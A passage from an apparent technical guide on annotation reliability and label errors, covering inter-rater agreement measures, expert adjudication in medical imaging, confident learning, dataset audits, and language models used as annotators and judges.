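Many teams average several annotators' scores for each item. The average is more reliable than a single score because the annotators' errors partly cancel out, and the Spearman-Brown formula predicts the gain in reliability.

Think of each doctor's score as a signal, which depends on the eye, plus an error, which depends on the doctor. Call the variance (the spread) of the signal S and that of the errors E. The reliability of a single doctor, r, is the share of the total that comes from the signal:

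r = S / (S + E).

This is also the correlation one would expect between two doctors' scores. When k doctors' errors are independent, averaging leaves the signal alone and shrinks the error variance to E / k. Substituting that into the first equation and simplifying gives

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

If r is 0.5, three doctors give 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. Five give 0.83 and nine give 0.90, so each extra doctor adds less than the one before.

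*k-Rater Reliability* (2022) says that when a dataset's labels combine several annotators' answers, the correct figure is the reliability of the combined label. That is sensible, as long as every label is an average. A team that has three doctors score the first 500 photographs and one doctor score the other 9,500 can't claim the three-doctor reliability of 0.75 for the whole set.

The formula also depends on independent errors, and doctors who trained together or use the same manual may make the same mistakes. Suppose S and E are both 1, but half of each doctor's error variance comes from a fault in a shared manual. The shared part looks like signal, because it makes the doctors agree. Their scores correlate at 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, and the formula promises 0.90 for an average of three. But the share of that average's variance that comes from the eyes is only

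1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 / 3) = 0.60.

No number of doctors with the same manual can raise it above 0.67, although the formula's prediction keeps rising toward 1.

### Repeating the work with other people

Having a different group repeat the work can reveal errors that the first group shares. Wong and colleagues asked annotators in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur to judge facial expressions in short videos, and collected four million judgments. The videos, platform and form were the same in each city.

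They measured agreement between cities with cross-kappa, which has the same structure as alpha but compares only pairs made up of one label from each collection. If the second collection repeats the first perfectly, cross-kappa equals the kappa within each one. Annotators who disagree a lot within their own city will also disagree with those in other cities, so Wong and colleagues also calculate a normalized version:

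normalized cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(kappa of first collection × kappa of second collection).

A value of 1 means that the two groups differ no more from each other than they do internally. Three of the results are quite different from each other:

| Emotion | Cities | Kappa within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
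| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

People in Mexico City and Budapest largely recognized sadness in the same faces. Few people agreed about awe in any city, so we can't infer much about differences between the cities from the low cross-kappa. Contentment is the worrying case because annotators within each city agreed with each other reasonably well, but there was no detectable agreement between the cities. A company that had collected labels only in Kuala Lumpur would have seen a kappa of 0.64 and had no reason to suspect that people elsewhere would choose different faces.

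For contemplation, kappa was 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur, 0.12 in Budapest and 0.05 in Mexico City. An ordinary confidence interval would not have predicted a range this wide, because it assumes the annotators always come from the same population.

The normalized figure becomes unstable when internal agreement is low. For awe, a change of only 0.03 in cross-kappa would change the normalized figure by 0.25. Wong and colleagues also say that researchers still need to work out confidence intervals and study how the measure behaves when a label is very rare. These open questions currently limit its use for screening data.

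Most teams can't afford to repeat a whole collection, but Wong and colleagues suggest having trusted annotators relabel a random sample. For instance, two specialists could grade 300 of the photographs a crowd has already graded. If the crowd workers agree with each other much more than the specialists do, they may be copying each other or following instructions that are too simple. If agreement within each group is similar but the cross-kappa between them is low, the two groups are consistently looking for different things. Unlike a comparison with a "ground truth", this method doesn't require the specialists to always be right.

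### Nine repeated collections

*Collect, Measure, Repeat*, by Inel, Tim Draws and Lora Aroyo, arranges such measures into a sequence. A team first calculates alpha for one collection, then examines how much the answers to each item vary and tests how many annotators it needs before alpha settles. Next, it repeats the collection at another time or with other people, and checks whether the combined answers for each item are similar (stability) and whether individual annotators agree across collections (cross-kappa).

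Inel and colleagues tried this on nine published datasets that researchers had collected three to five times. Five of the nine come from one task, in which people chose the concepts that were relevant to a news video:

| Task | Items | Annotators per item | Repeats | Agreement | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News videos (five datasets) | 59–969 | 15 | 3, at least three months apart | 0.25–0.44 | High (correlations of 0.85–0.91) |
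| Facial expressions | More than 1,000 | 2 | 4, with different groups | 0.13–0.50 | Low |
| Clothing reviews | 20 | At least 68 | 5, a week apart | 0.20–0.41 | High |
| Tweets about disasters | 20 | At least 68 | 5, a week apart | 0.59–0.72 | High |
| Similarity of two words | 353 | 13–16 | 3, over about 20 years | 0.50–0.59 | Medium to high (0.84–0.95) |

People agreed poorly on the news videos, but the share who chose each concept hardly changed when the labeling was repeated. The Spearman-Brown formula explains how averaging many unreliable answers can give such a stable result. For the largest of the five datasets, alpha averaged 0.42, which predicts a reliability of 0.92 when 15 people's answers are averaged, and the correlations between repeats were 0.90. For the dataset with the lowest agreement, the formula predicts 0.86, and the correlations were 0.85 to 0.87. Some people may have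 taken part more than once, which could have raised the correlations.

By the same formula, if the first collection of word pairs had differed from the two later ones only by random error, its results should have correlated with theirs at about 0.94 or 0.95. The actual correlations were only 0.84 and 0.87, while the two later collections, from the same platform, correlated at 0.95. The gap therefore reflects changes over two decades or differences between the groups of people. A dataset can go out of date even when nobody made a mistake. For example, "Maradona" and "football" got a high similarity score in the first collection and very low ones later, as did "Arafat" and "peace".

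The facial expressions were the least stable. The fourth group, which was international, had the lowest agreement, at 0.13. With only two annotators per video, the correlations would have been modest even without cultural differences, but the separate cross-kappa results support the view that annotators' background matters. Inel and colleagues advise collecting such labels from separate groups of similar people and comparing the groups.

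Two of their conclusions seem too strong. They rate the reviews and tweets as highly stable partly because a statistical test found an association between the majority answers in each pair of repeats. But answers can be associated without being the same, and there were only 20 items. They also report that reviews and tweets need around 90 annotators per item, compared with 6 for the largest video dataset. These figures are based on when alpha stops fluctuating, and alpha fluctuates more in a small dataset. Among the video datasets, the one with 969 items needed 6 annotators, those with 208 to 234 needed 11 or 12, and the one with 59 needed 14. The figure of 90 may therefore be due more to the small number of items than to the difficulty of the task.

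Overall agreement coefficients can also mask differences between labels, items and annotators, as Artstein warns in a chapter on annotation. In the disaster tweets, agreement on "injured or dead people" was between 0.82 and 0.95, but agreement on "missing, trapped, or found people" was about zero in all five repeats. Annotators rarely chose that second label, which may explain the low agreement, but a rescue service would need exactly those tweets.

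### Where the 0.8 rule comes from

Many researchers treat a kappa or alpha of 0.8 as proof that labels are good enough. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) trace this threshold to Klaus Krippendorff, who observed in 1980 that in content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was below 0.8. Other fields then adopted the threshold for different purposes. On a competing scale from 1977, 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial", and journals often ask for 0.6.

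Reidsma and Carletta tested the rule for machine learning on simulated data, so they knew the true labels. They created 3,000 examples with five possible labels, then simulated a human coder's errors to produce 200 versions of the labels, with kappas from 0 to 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 examples and tested it on the rest, once against the coder's labels and once against the true ones.

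When the errors were random, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the coder's, even when kappa was very low. It had not learned the noise, so the test counted some of its correct answers as wrong. When the coder instead overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and at low kappas its test score was too high. If the input was only weakly related to the true label, the score could be too high even with a kappa above 0.8. Labels with random errors and a kappa of 0.5 can therefore be safer than labels with a kappa of 0.8 from a coder who overuses one label.

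They advise looking for patterns among the disagreements. With yes-or-no labels, a team can count how often each doctor said yes when the two disagreed. If 40 disagreements split 20 to 20, the doctors apply similar thresholds, but a split of 35 to 5 means one doctor flags far more readily than the other.

This check can't reveal errors that both doctors make. Suppose the instructions say to mark an eye as diseased only if there is visible bleeding. Of 1,000 eyes, 100 are diseased, but only 42 of those show any bleeding. Both doctors flag the same 38 of the 42, and each flags a different two of the remaining four. Kappa is 0.95, well above the usual cutoffs, because bleeding is easier to judge than disease. But both doctors have labeled the 58 diseased eyes without bleeding as healthy.

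Agreement can be high for other bad reasons. James notes that tight deadlines may push annotators toward the same superficial judgments, and that experts with similar backgrounds can reinforce each other's biases. A form that shows the second doctor what the first one wrote would also raise agreement. High agreement also doesn't help if the label is a poor proxy, since two clerks can copy the same hospital bill perfectly.

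A strict cutoff can also reject good data. Wong and colleagues report that annotators who judge whether online comments are toxic typically reach agreement of only 0.2 to 0.4, and they call fixed thresholds unreasonable for subjective work. A team that insists on 0.8 may drop the difficult cases or simplify the instructions until people agree, and either would make the dataset less faithful. Very low agreement does show that no single person's label can be trusted for an individual case, but it is hard to conclude much more without looking at what the annotators disagree about.

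### Why many teams don't measure agreement

Many of the practitioners Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed in 2020 had too little time and too little access to domain experts to calculate inter-rater or intra-rater reliability. If a specialist spends two minutes on each photograph, a second opinion on 1,000 photographs takes about 33 hours. Some projects had trouble getting even one opinion. Teams instead found problems with subjective labels when they reviewed the data by hand with clients or field partners, or after the labels had caused trouble.

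Consistency is also hard to measure in old records, because they usually contain only one decision per case. The participant who worked with past insurance claims asked, "How can you tell whether data is inaccurate or accurate?" Two assessors could independently judge 200 of the old claims. Their agreement wouldn't show whether the original decisions were accurate, but if they often disagreed, the team would learn that the outcome of a claim depended heavily on who had handled it.

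Small samples measure agreement less precisely when the condition is rare. If the two eye doctors had both labeled only 200 photographs, the 95 percent interval for kappa would run from about 0.3 to 0.8, because each doctor would have flagged only about ten. A team with 10,000 photographs could get a better estimate by having the second doctor label all 500 that the first one flagged and a random sample of the others, without revealing which are which, and then reweighting the results.

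Wong and colleagues observe that the creators of some of the most cited datasets, including ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs, never reported inter-rater reliability. Those projects had plenty of attention and resources, so cost doesn't fully explain the omission.

### Agreement between people and language models

Language models now label data and judge other models' answers, so researchers also measure how well these models agree with people. James cites a 2025 study by Bojić and colleagues that compared several models with human annotators on sentiment, political leaning, emotional intensity and sarcasm. The models often matched human reliability on structured tasks but did worse on nuanced or emotional ones. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so the gap may have narrowed.

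Models are often more consistent than people, but consistency is weak evidence that they are right. A model set to give its most likely answer will usually give the same answer to the same input, even when that answer is wrong.

A model can agree with people better than they agree with each other. If two doctors' scores correlate at 0.5, a model that captured only what their scores have in common, with no random error of its own, would correlate with each doctor's scores at √0.5, or about 0.71. The correlation would be the same if part of what the scores have in common were a mistake, so only evidence from outside the labels can show whether the shared part is correct.

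Panels of several models, like doctors who share a manual, can agree because they make the same mistakes. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) estimates the reliability of five language-model judges by applying the Spearman-Brown formula to the average correlation between one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each of the other four. This average leaves out six of the ten possible pairs. The paper treats the estimate as an upper bound because the judges come from different companies and are not interchangeable. If the models learned from much of the same text, they may also share errors that adding judges would not cancel out. A team could look for such errors by having specialists label a sample and calculating cross-kappa between the specialists and the panel.

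## Combining expert judgments and correcting labels

Three doctors may give the same photograph three different grades, but most training programs accept only one label. A team can count votes, ask the doctors to discuss the case, or estimate how reliable each doctor is. All of these methods leave some wrong labels, so teams also need ways to find errors in a finished dataset.

### Voting and discussion

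If three doctors each catch 80 percent of diseased eyes and their misses are independent, a majority vote catches 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6 percent. Voting corrects errors that only one doctor makes but not those that most of them make, and it can overrule the one doctor who noticed a faint spot.

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) measured what discussion adds to experts' separate grades. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,813 photographs for diabetic retinopathy on a five-step scale, from no disease to the most severe form. They then reviewed every photograph they had disagreed on, partly in live sessions, until all three agreed on a grade.

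Measured against the final grades, individual specialists had caught 74 to 82 percent of the 210 eyes with moderate or worse disease, and taking their majority vote raised this to 88 percent. In discussion, the specialists identified the 25 eyes that the vote had missed. They changed 113 grades in total, 97 of them to a more severe grade.

Three ophthalmologists also graded the photographs, and their majority grade differed from the specialists' final grade on 193 of them, mostly because someone had overlooked the right answer. The most common reason, in 69 cases, was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Another 39 cases involved artifacts, such as dust on the lens that looked like disease.

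The final grades aren't perfect either. The specialists discussed only photographs on which they had disagreed, so any photograph in which all three missed disease stayed labeled "healthy". They also agreed on more precise boundaries between grades as they worked, and another panel might have drawn them elsewhere. Krause and colleagues recommend comparing different panels.

Discussion is slow, so the team used it for only 3,737 of the photographs for developing the model, equal to 0.22 percent of the training images. They used these to choose the model's settings and left the other 1.6 million labels alone. The table gives the AUC for detecting moderate or worse disease:

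| Test labels | Earlier model | Earlier model with sharper images | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| After discussion | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The final model also had more training data and a newer design, so the discussed labels alone can't explain the gain. Those labels were more clearly useful for measuring performance. For mild or worse disease, sharper images raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the discussed labels, but by less than 0.01 against the majority labels. A microaneurysm filled at most about one pixel in the older, smaller images. A model that could detect microaneurysms in the sharper images would have been marked wrong wherever the majority had missed them.

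### Estimating each grader's error rates

A majority vote gives a careless grader the same weight as an excellent one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a procedure that estimates how accurate each grader is, even when nobody knows the true labels. For yes-or-no labels it works like this:

1. Give each photograph a provisional probability of disease, such as the share of graders who said "disease".
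2. Treating those probabilities as correct, estimate how common the disease is, and each grader's sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes flagged) and specificity (the share of healthy eyes cleared).
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability for each photograph, giving more weight to the better graders.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For step 3, suppose 10 percent of eyes are diseased. Two graders with 80 percent sensitivity and specificity say "disease". A third, with 95 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity, says "healthy". The chance of an eye being diseased and getting these three answers is

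0.10 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.0032.

The chance of an eye being healthy and getting them is

0.90 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.99 = 0.0356.

The probability of disease is therefore 0.0032 / (0.0032 + 0.0356), or about 8 percent, although the majority of graders said "disease". The two weaker graders' positive answers each multiply the odds of disease by 4, or by 16 together, but the third grader's negative answer divides the odds by about 20.

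The probability of disease depends heavily on the third grader's sensitivity. If the sensitivity were 80 percent instead of 95, the probability would be 26 percent. If a team tested this grader on 40 diseased eyes and the grader identified 38 correctly, the team could conclude only that the sensitivity was probably between 83 and 99 percent. The probability of disease could then be from 2 to 23 percent.

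The procedure also assumes that graders make their mistakes independently. Suppose two of three graders trained together and both miss the same faint bleeds, while the third detects them. The procedure will tend to treat the pair as accurate and the third grader's correct answers as false alarms. It can then do worse than a majority vote, because it also gives the third grader less weight on other photographs.

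Renjie He (2026), in *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?*, found that the extra calculation can do worse than a majority vote. The study tested STAPLE, a version of the same model that combines doctors' outlines of organs and tumors. In simulations where the target filled 5 percent of the image, STAPLE's result scored 0.28 out of 1 for overlap with the true outline, compared with 0.84 for a majority vote. The calculation also often settled on a poor solution, depending on the starting values. Renjie He recommends majority voting for panels of up to ten. Simulated outlines differ greatly from labels for whole photographs, but rare diseases cause a similar difficulty, because there are few positive cases from which to estimate anyone's sensitivity.

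Estimates of each grader's error rate seem most useful when graders differ a lot in skill, each has labeled hundreds of cases, and the team can check the estimates against a sample that experts have discussed. With three similarly skilled doctors and a few hundred photographs, it is safer to have the doctors vote and then discuss the cases on which they disagree.

### Who sets the reference

Many medical studies still rely on only one or two graders. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 167 datasets used to test eye-image software. Seventeen percent had one grader, 26 percent had two and 25 percent had three or more. Almost a third didn't specify a number.

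Some of the single-grader studies included a second opinion only where the software and the grader disagreed, which favors the software. Suppose they agree on 90 of 100 photographs, and a senior doctor who reviews the other ten agrees with the software on six. The software's measured accuracy rises from 90 to 96 percent. But if the software and the grader were both wrong on five of the 90, its true accuracy is 91 percent.

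A senior doctor's decision may not be independent evidence. In *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification*, a study of images from heart-surgery patients, a senior expert set the final label after seeing three colleagues' labels. The final label matched their majority in all 115 treated cases, including 45 where one of the three dissented. Against this reference, the experts scored 77 to 92 percent and five AI setups scored 45 to 67 percent. The gap is large, but the experts were scored against labels they may have influenced. The paper warns that agreement with this reference is not independent validation.

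Labels also depend on what experts look at. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists labeled 650 chest X-rays without the written reports, then labeled the reports without the X-rays. A senior radiologist settled their disagreements about the images. Switching from image labels to report labels changed the models' scores and rankings, and for some diseases the best model under one set of labels failed under the other. Doctors write reports knowing the patient's history, so the two sets contain different information. Image labels are suitable for testing what software can detect in an X-ray, but they aren't enough for a hospital that cares about the final diagnosis.

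A panel of experts can't find disease that the image doesn't show. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* reviewed 44 studies of software that looks for inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In 34 of them, the reference diagnosis came from someone reading the same X-ray the software had analyzed, or the reviewers couldn't tell where it came from. If the inflammation is invisible on the X-ray, dentists can discuss it and still agree on the wrong diagnosis. A CT scan or a later examination would be better evidence.

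### Keeping the disagreement

Annotators sometimes disagree about examples that have no single right answer. In 2015 Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued against treating every disagreement between annotators as an error. Disagreement can mean that an example is ambiguous or that the categories overlap, and a team that keeps only the majority label loses this information. If six of ten doctors see disease in a photograph, the team could label it "60 percent disease" instead of "disease". A model trained on such labels can learn to give less confident answers for similar photographs.

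Research on lung ultrasound supports keeping the individual votes. In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, experts were unanimous on only about half of the video clips. Crowd members, who gave about 41 opinions per clip, tended to disagree with one another on the same clips that divided the experts (correlation 0.70). Where at least 80 percent of the crowd agreed, its answer matched the experts' consensus 96 percent of the time. A team could therefore accept the crowd's answer on those clips and send the others to experts.

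A team that stores only the winning label loses the record of how much the experts disagreed. *Ran Score* (2026) describes a reference set in which six radiologists voted on each label without discussion, and says that the result preserves the variability between readers. Only the separate votes preserve it, because a vote of four to two produces the same final label as a vote of six to zero.

Distributions can mislead because a split vote can also come from carelessness. If nine of ten doctors miss a microaneurysm, "10 percent disease" is a wrong label. Most of the disagreements in the eye study came from oversights like this, and discussion was the right way to resolve them. A distribution also depends on which doctors voted, so adding five stricter colleagues would change it even if the eye stayed the same.

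The nurse also has to decide whether to refer each patient, and the team can keep the probabilities to guide that decision. If missing a case is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the nurse should refer anyone whose chance of disease is above 1 in 21, or 4.8 percent. The nurse should therefore refer the patient whose eye has an 8 percent probability of disease, even though that eye is probably healthy.

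For a high-stakes test set, a single label reached through discussion is usually best when the question has a correct answer, with an option for "cannot tell from this image". Distributions of labels are better for training on borderline cases, and for questions such as whether a comment is offensive, where people disagree because their values differ. Storing the individual votes takes very little space and lets a later team combine them differently.

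### Ranking labels by loss

When a dataset has only one label per example, a trained model can help find the errors. Loss is the penalty a model gets in training for a poor prediction. The usual formula is

loss = −ln(probability the model gives to the recorded label).

If the label is "healthy" and the model gives "healthy" a probability of 98 percent, the loss is 0.02. If the model gives it 2 percent, the loss is 3.9. A team has people review the examples with the highest losses. This works when most labels are right, because a model that has learned the general pattern will make confident predictions that contradict some of the wrong labels.

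A hard example can have a high loss even when its label is correct. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) studied ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, for which other researchers had collected new labels. All 66 classifiers in one group got the same 1,892 photographs wrong. Of those that could be judged, 61 percent had a wrong label, compared with 11.1 percent of all photographs. When Guo instead selected the same number of photographs by low average confidence in the label, which is close to ranking by loss, 58 percent had wrong labels.

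With either method, a reviewer finds wrong labels about five times as fast as by checking at random. But about four in ten of the selected labels were right, so a team that deleted every selected case would lose some of its most unusual ones. The first list included only 3.8 percent of the photographs, so it missed about four fifths of the wrong labels.

Ranking by loss also gets worse if training continues for too long, because the model memorizes the wrong labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained image models until the models reproduced 99 to 100 percent of the wrong labels. On a dataset where people had mislabeled 40 percent of the images, the loss separated right from wrong labels with an AUC of only 0.73 to 0.76. A new method reached 0.94 to 0.96. For each example, it measures which parts of the network would change with further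 training on the label, and compares that pattern with the average pattern for each label. A simpler precaution is to calculate each example's loss with a model that wasn't trained on it.

### Confident learning

Confident learning includes that precaution and also estimates how many labels are wrong. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes the method, which is available as free software. Suppose a team has 900 photographs labeled "healthy" and 100 labeled "disease".

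1. The team divides the photographs into four parts, trains a model on three and applies it to the fourth. It repeats this until every photograph has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it.
2. It sets a threshold for each label, equal to the average probability the model gives that label among the photographs that carry it. Say this is 0.90 for "healthy" and 0.70 for "disease".
3. It checks which thresholds each photograph reaches, picking the more probable label if there is more than one. A photograph labeled "healthy" with a 75 percent probability of disease counts as a likely error. One with a 60 percent probability of disease reaches neither threshold, so it doesn't count.
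4. It puts the counts in a table of recorded labels against likely labels, and scales them up. If 800 of the 900 "healthy" photographs reached a threshold and 40 of those look diseased, the estimate is 5 percent of 900, or 45 errors.
5. It ranks the suspicious photographs, removes the worst and trains again. In a high-stakes project, an expert should review them first.

The separate thresholds matter because models are often more confident about common labels. If a model rarely assigns "disease" a probability above 70 percent, a 75 percent prediction from that model is strong evidence for the label.

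The method assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true label. In the eye example, every diseased eye would have to be equally likely to be mislabeled "healthy". In practice, doctors miss small bleeds more often than large ones, and a model trained on their labels can learn to ignore small bleeds.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) shows that confident learning can miss most of the labels that human reviewers reject or doubt. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, which researchers use to test software that sorts documents into 16 types. Seven students spent about two years checking every label, and the project lead reviewed all their "no" and "unsure" verdicts. Confident learning, tested with 11 models on the 40,000 test pages, found only 10.5 to 22.8 percent of the labels that the review had marked as wrong or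 unsure, and the model that scored best on the original test found the fewest. Of the pages that confident learning flagged, 40 to 57 percent had labels that the review had also marked as wrong or unsure.

The likely reason is that the errors follow a pattern. Of the pages labeled "letter" for which the reviewers found a better label, 84 percent were memos. A model trained on thousands of memos labeled "letter" is unlikely to flag another one as mislabeled.

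### How many labels are wrong

The best-known early survey, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), used confident learning to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and had people check the flagged ones. It estimated that, on average across the test sets, at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong. The true rate was probably higher, because people didn't check the rest.

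More recent audits have found more errors, partly by checking every example. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel ImageNet's validation photographs. *SALUS* (2026) examined BIRD and Spider, two collections of questions paired with the database queries that answer them.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | How the audit worked |
|---|---|---|
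| Ten test sets (2021) | At least 3.3% on average | People checked labels flagged by software |
| ImageNet validation set | About 12% | People relabeled all 50,000 photographs |
| RVL-CDIP | 10.5% | People reviewed all 400,000 pages |
| Spider | 27% (21–33%) | AI agents flagged errors; people checked a sample of 200 |
| BIRD, November 2025 version | 37% (30–43%) | Same as for Spider |

These rates aren't directly comparable, because each audit used its own definition of an error. The RVL-CDIP figure includes pages that fit none of the 16 types and pages that fit two. Audits of the same photographs can also differ. Guo calculates that 11.1 percent of the ImageNet labels are wrong according to the new annotations by Volkov and colleagues, and 15.7 percent according to an older set. The two sets agree on whether a label is right for 86 percent of the photographs.

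Volkov and colleagues had expected to write reliable guidelines in advance, but kept finding cases the guidelines didn't cover, such as whether a toy gun is a gun. They now think annotation on this scale can't be finished in one pass. Correcting some errors also required evidence from outside the image. One photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, an American snake that looks nearly identical to a non-expert, so a vote among non-experts could easily have kept the wrong label. The team confirmed the species by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

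### When the checker has learned the mistake

Gopinath and colleagues interviewed an automotive engineer about lane markings. The engineer used a model's loss to choose which driving sequences to relabel, although the model had been trained on the same labels.

Suppose annotators mark lanes in 1,000 sequences. In 50, they make random slips. In another 50, filmed on wet roads, they all trace the reflection of the lane marking instead of the marking. The model can't predict the random slips, so those sequences have a high loss and the team corrects most of them. But the model can learn to trace reflections on wet roads, so the wet-road sequences have a low loss and nobody reviews them.

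The procedure can even spread the mistake. If one careful annotator traces the real marking on a wet road, that sequence will have a high loss, and a hurried reviewer may "correct" it to match the others. After a few rounds, the labels would be more consistent with each other but less faithful to the real markings.

Some pages in the RVL-CDIP dataset are placeholders whose only text is a notice that the image is not available online, and most of them are labeled as advertisements. Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and each one classified all 54 placeholder pages in the test set as advertisements, including 11 that had other labels. A reviewer who checked only the pages where predictions and labels disagreed would see those 11 and miss the 43 labeled "advertisement", though none of the 54 is an advertisement.

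The feedback loop is more direct if a model produces the labels. Another practitioner told Gopinath and colleagues about "an infinite loop of models training on their own data". Participants therefore kept some human checks. These help only if the reviewers can notice the shared mistake, so the wet-road labels need a reviewer who hasn't seen the existing lines, or a separate measurement such as a surveyed map.

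### Language models as annotators and checkers

A language model that didn't learn from a dataset's labels may help find mistakes that a model trained on them would miss. Volkov and colleagues looked at difficult photographs for which GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, gave a different answer from their trained annotators. The annotators accepted the model's answer or added it to their own in about half of the cases, and kept their original answer in the rest. The researchers conclude that people and models together do better than either alone. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, and annotators would probably accept more of their answers.

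Models that check labels can still miss many errors. Guo had one annotator label a sample from ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, without seeing the original labels. Based on the annotator's answers, an estimated 10 percent of the original labels were wrong. Two AI judges found only 4 percent and missed most of the errors the annotator found. The human estimate is also uncertain, since it comes from a single annotator and has an interval of 5 to 16 percent.

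High overall agreement can hide serious errors. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, a language model judged AI-written radiology explanations for patients and agreed with a panel of radiologists 90.5 percent of the time. In two of 1,200 cases, it gave the top score to an answer that the panel considered inaccurate. The study reports this as a critical miss rate of 0.17 percent, which is a share of all the answers rather than of the inaccurate ones. If only 20 answers were inaccurate, the model missed 10 percent of them.

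Many teams have experts review only the cases where a model and a person disagree. *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026) did this for data from stroke patients' records, sampling 20 disagreements for each of eight variables. Two senior physicians and four medical students voted, with weights from 0.7 for each physician down to 0.1 for the newest students. Reviewing only disagreements shows whether the model or the staff tends to be right when they differ, but not how often both make the same mistake.

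Suppose a model and the staff agree on 9,000 of 10,000 labels and disagree on 1,000. If 40 percent of the disputed labels and 2 percent of the agreed ones are wrong, there are 400 errors among the disputed labels and 180 among the agreed ones. Reviewing only the disputed labels would miss almost a third of the errors.

The safeguard is to have experts label a random sample of cases, including ones where everyone agrees, without seeing the existing label or the model's answer, since either could sway them. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), three annotators regraded images for osteoarthritis without seeing the original labels, the AI's predictions, the study participants' answers or each other's grades. They then discussed the cases they disagreed on. The paper reports results with both the old and new labels, and describes the new ones as a competing reference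 without assuming they are better.

A sample can also correct a model's error count, which is how *SALUS* estimated the rates for BIRD and Spider. If e is the true share of wrong labels,

share flagged = e × (share of wrong labels flagged) + (1 − e) × (share of right labels flagged).

Suppose AI agents flag 40 percent of a dataset. In a random sample checked by experts, the agents flagged 80 percent of the wrong labels and 10 percent of the right ones. Then e, the estimated share of wrong labels in the dataset, is (0.40 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 43 percent. The agents check the whole dataset, but their error rates are measured against the experts' answers, so the estimate is only as reliable as those answers.

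### Whether large datasets make wrong labels harmless

Developers sometimes argue that label errors don't matter if there are enough data. This can be true of random errors in training labels, because they leave cases in the right order, as the clerks' slips did in the loan example.

Random errors shrink the differences between cases. Suppose a clerk randomly flips 20 percent of yes-or-no labels. The share labeled "disease" becomes 74 percent among patients with a 90 percent chance of disease and 26 percent among those with a 10 percent chance, so the gap falls from 80 percentage points to 48. The model therefore needs roughly three times as many examples to detect the difference equally well (1 / 0.6² ≈ 2.8). A company with a billion clicks has more than enough data for this. But a medical dataset may have a million photographs and only 50 of a rare disease, and random errors don't reliably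 average out over 50 examples.

A large network can also memorize random errors instead of averaging them out. Li and colleagues removed the examples whose labels their method had flagged and retrained the models in 22 settings, some with artificial random errors and others with human mistakes. Accuracy on the test images rose by 11.6 percentage points on average, while removing the same number of examples at random changed it by no more than two points. The researchers had deliberately trained the models past the point of best performance, so a team that stops training earlier would gain less.

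Adding more data doesn't correct systematic labeling errors. RVL-CDIP has 320,000 training pages, which is plenty for 16 document types. Yet every model that Larson and Leach retrained on corrected labels did better on 1,002 documents from other sources. One image classifier improved from 87.7 to 95.6 percent. A simple text classifier gained only about one point, so the harm from mislabeling depends on the model as well as the labels.

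Wrong test labels are harmful however large the test set is, because adding pages only makes the same wrong score more precise. The best published model on RVL-CDIP scores 98.8 percent accuracy, although nearly 11 percent of the test labels are wrong by the audit's definition. Even if all of the model's apparent mistakes were on pages with wrong labels, it must have reproduced about nine in ten of the wrong labels. It could do so partly because the training set contains the same kinds of error, as well as near-copies of about 35 percent of the test pages.

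A test set with wrong labels penalizes models that haven't learned the same mistakes, as the old insurance decisions did. When Volkov and colleagues rescored models on the new ImageNet labels, accuracy rose by up to 1.2 percent for models trained on ImageNet and by 5 to 6 percent for multimodal language models. The new scoring also accepts any of several objects in a photograph, which may explain part of the difference. A team with little money for experts should correct its test set first.

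## Documentation, standards and legal requirements

Volkov and colleagues settled the label of one ImageNet snake by tracing its photograph to a biologist in Utah. Later users of most datasets can't do this because nobody kept the necessary information. Without a record of provenance, people outside the original team can hardly judge the data's reliability or fidelity, though the record itself doesn't improve either.

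### What to record

Somebody who inherits a set of eye photographs can't watch the nurse take them or ask the doctors what they counted as disease. That person needs written records of at least seven things:

| Record | What it helps a later user find out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument, settings and last service | Whether a change came from the world or the device | An air sensor reads lower after a year outdoors |
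| Place | Whether the data cover the places of use | City photographs train a model for villages |
| Time, with the time zone | Whether records from two sources line up | Satellite images and power readings |
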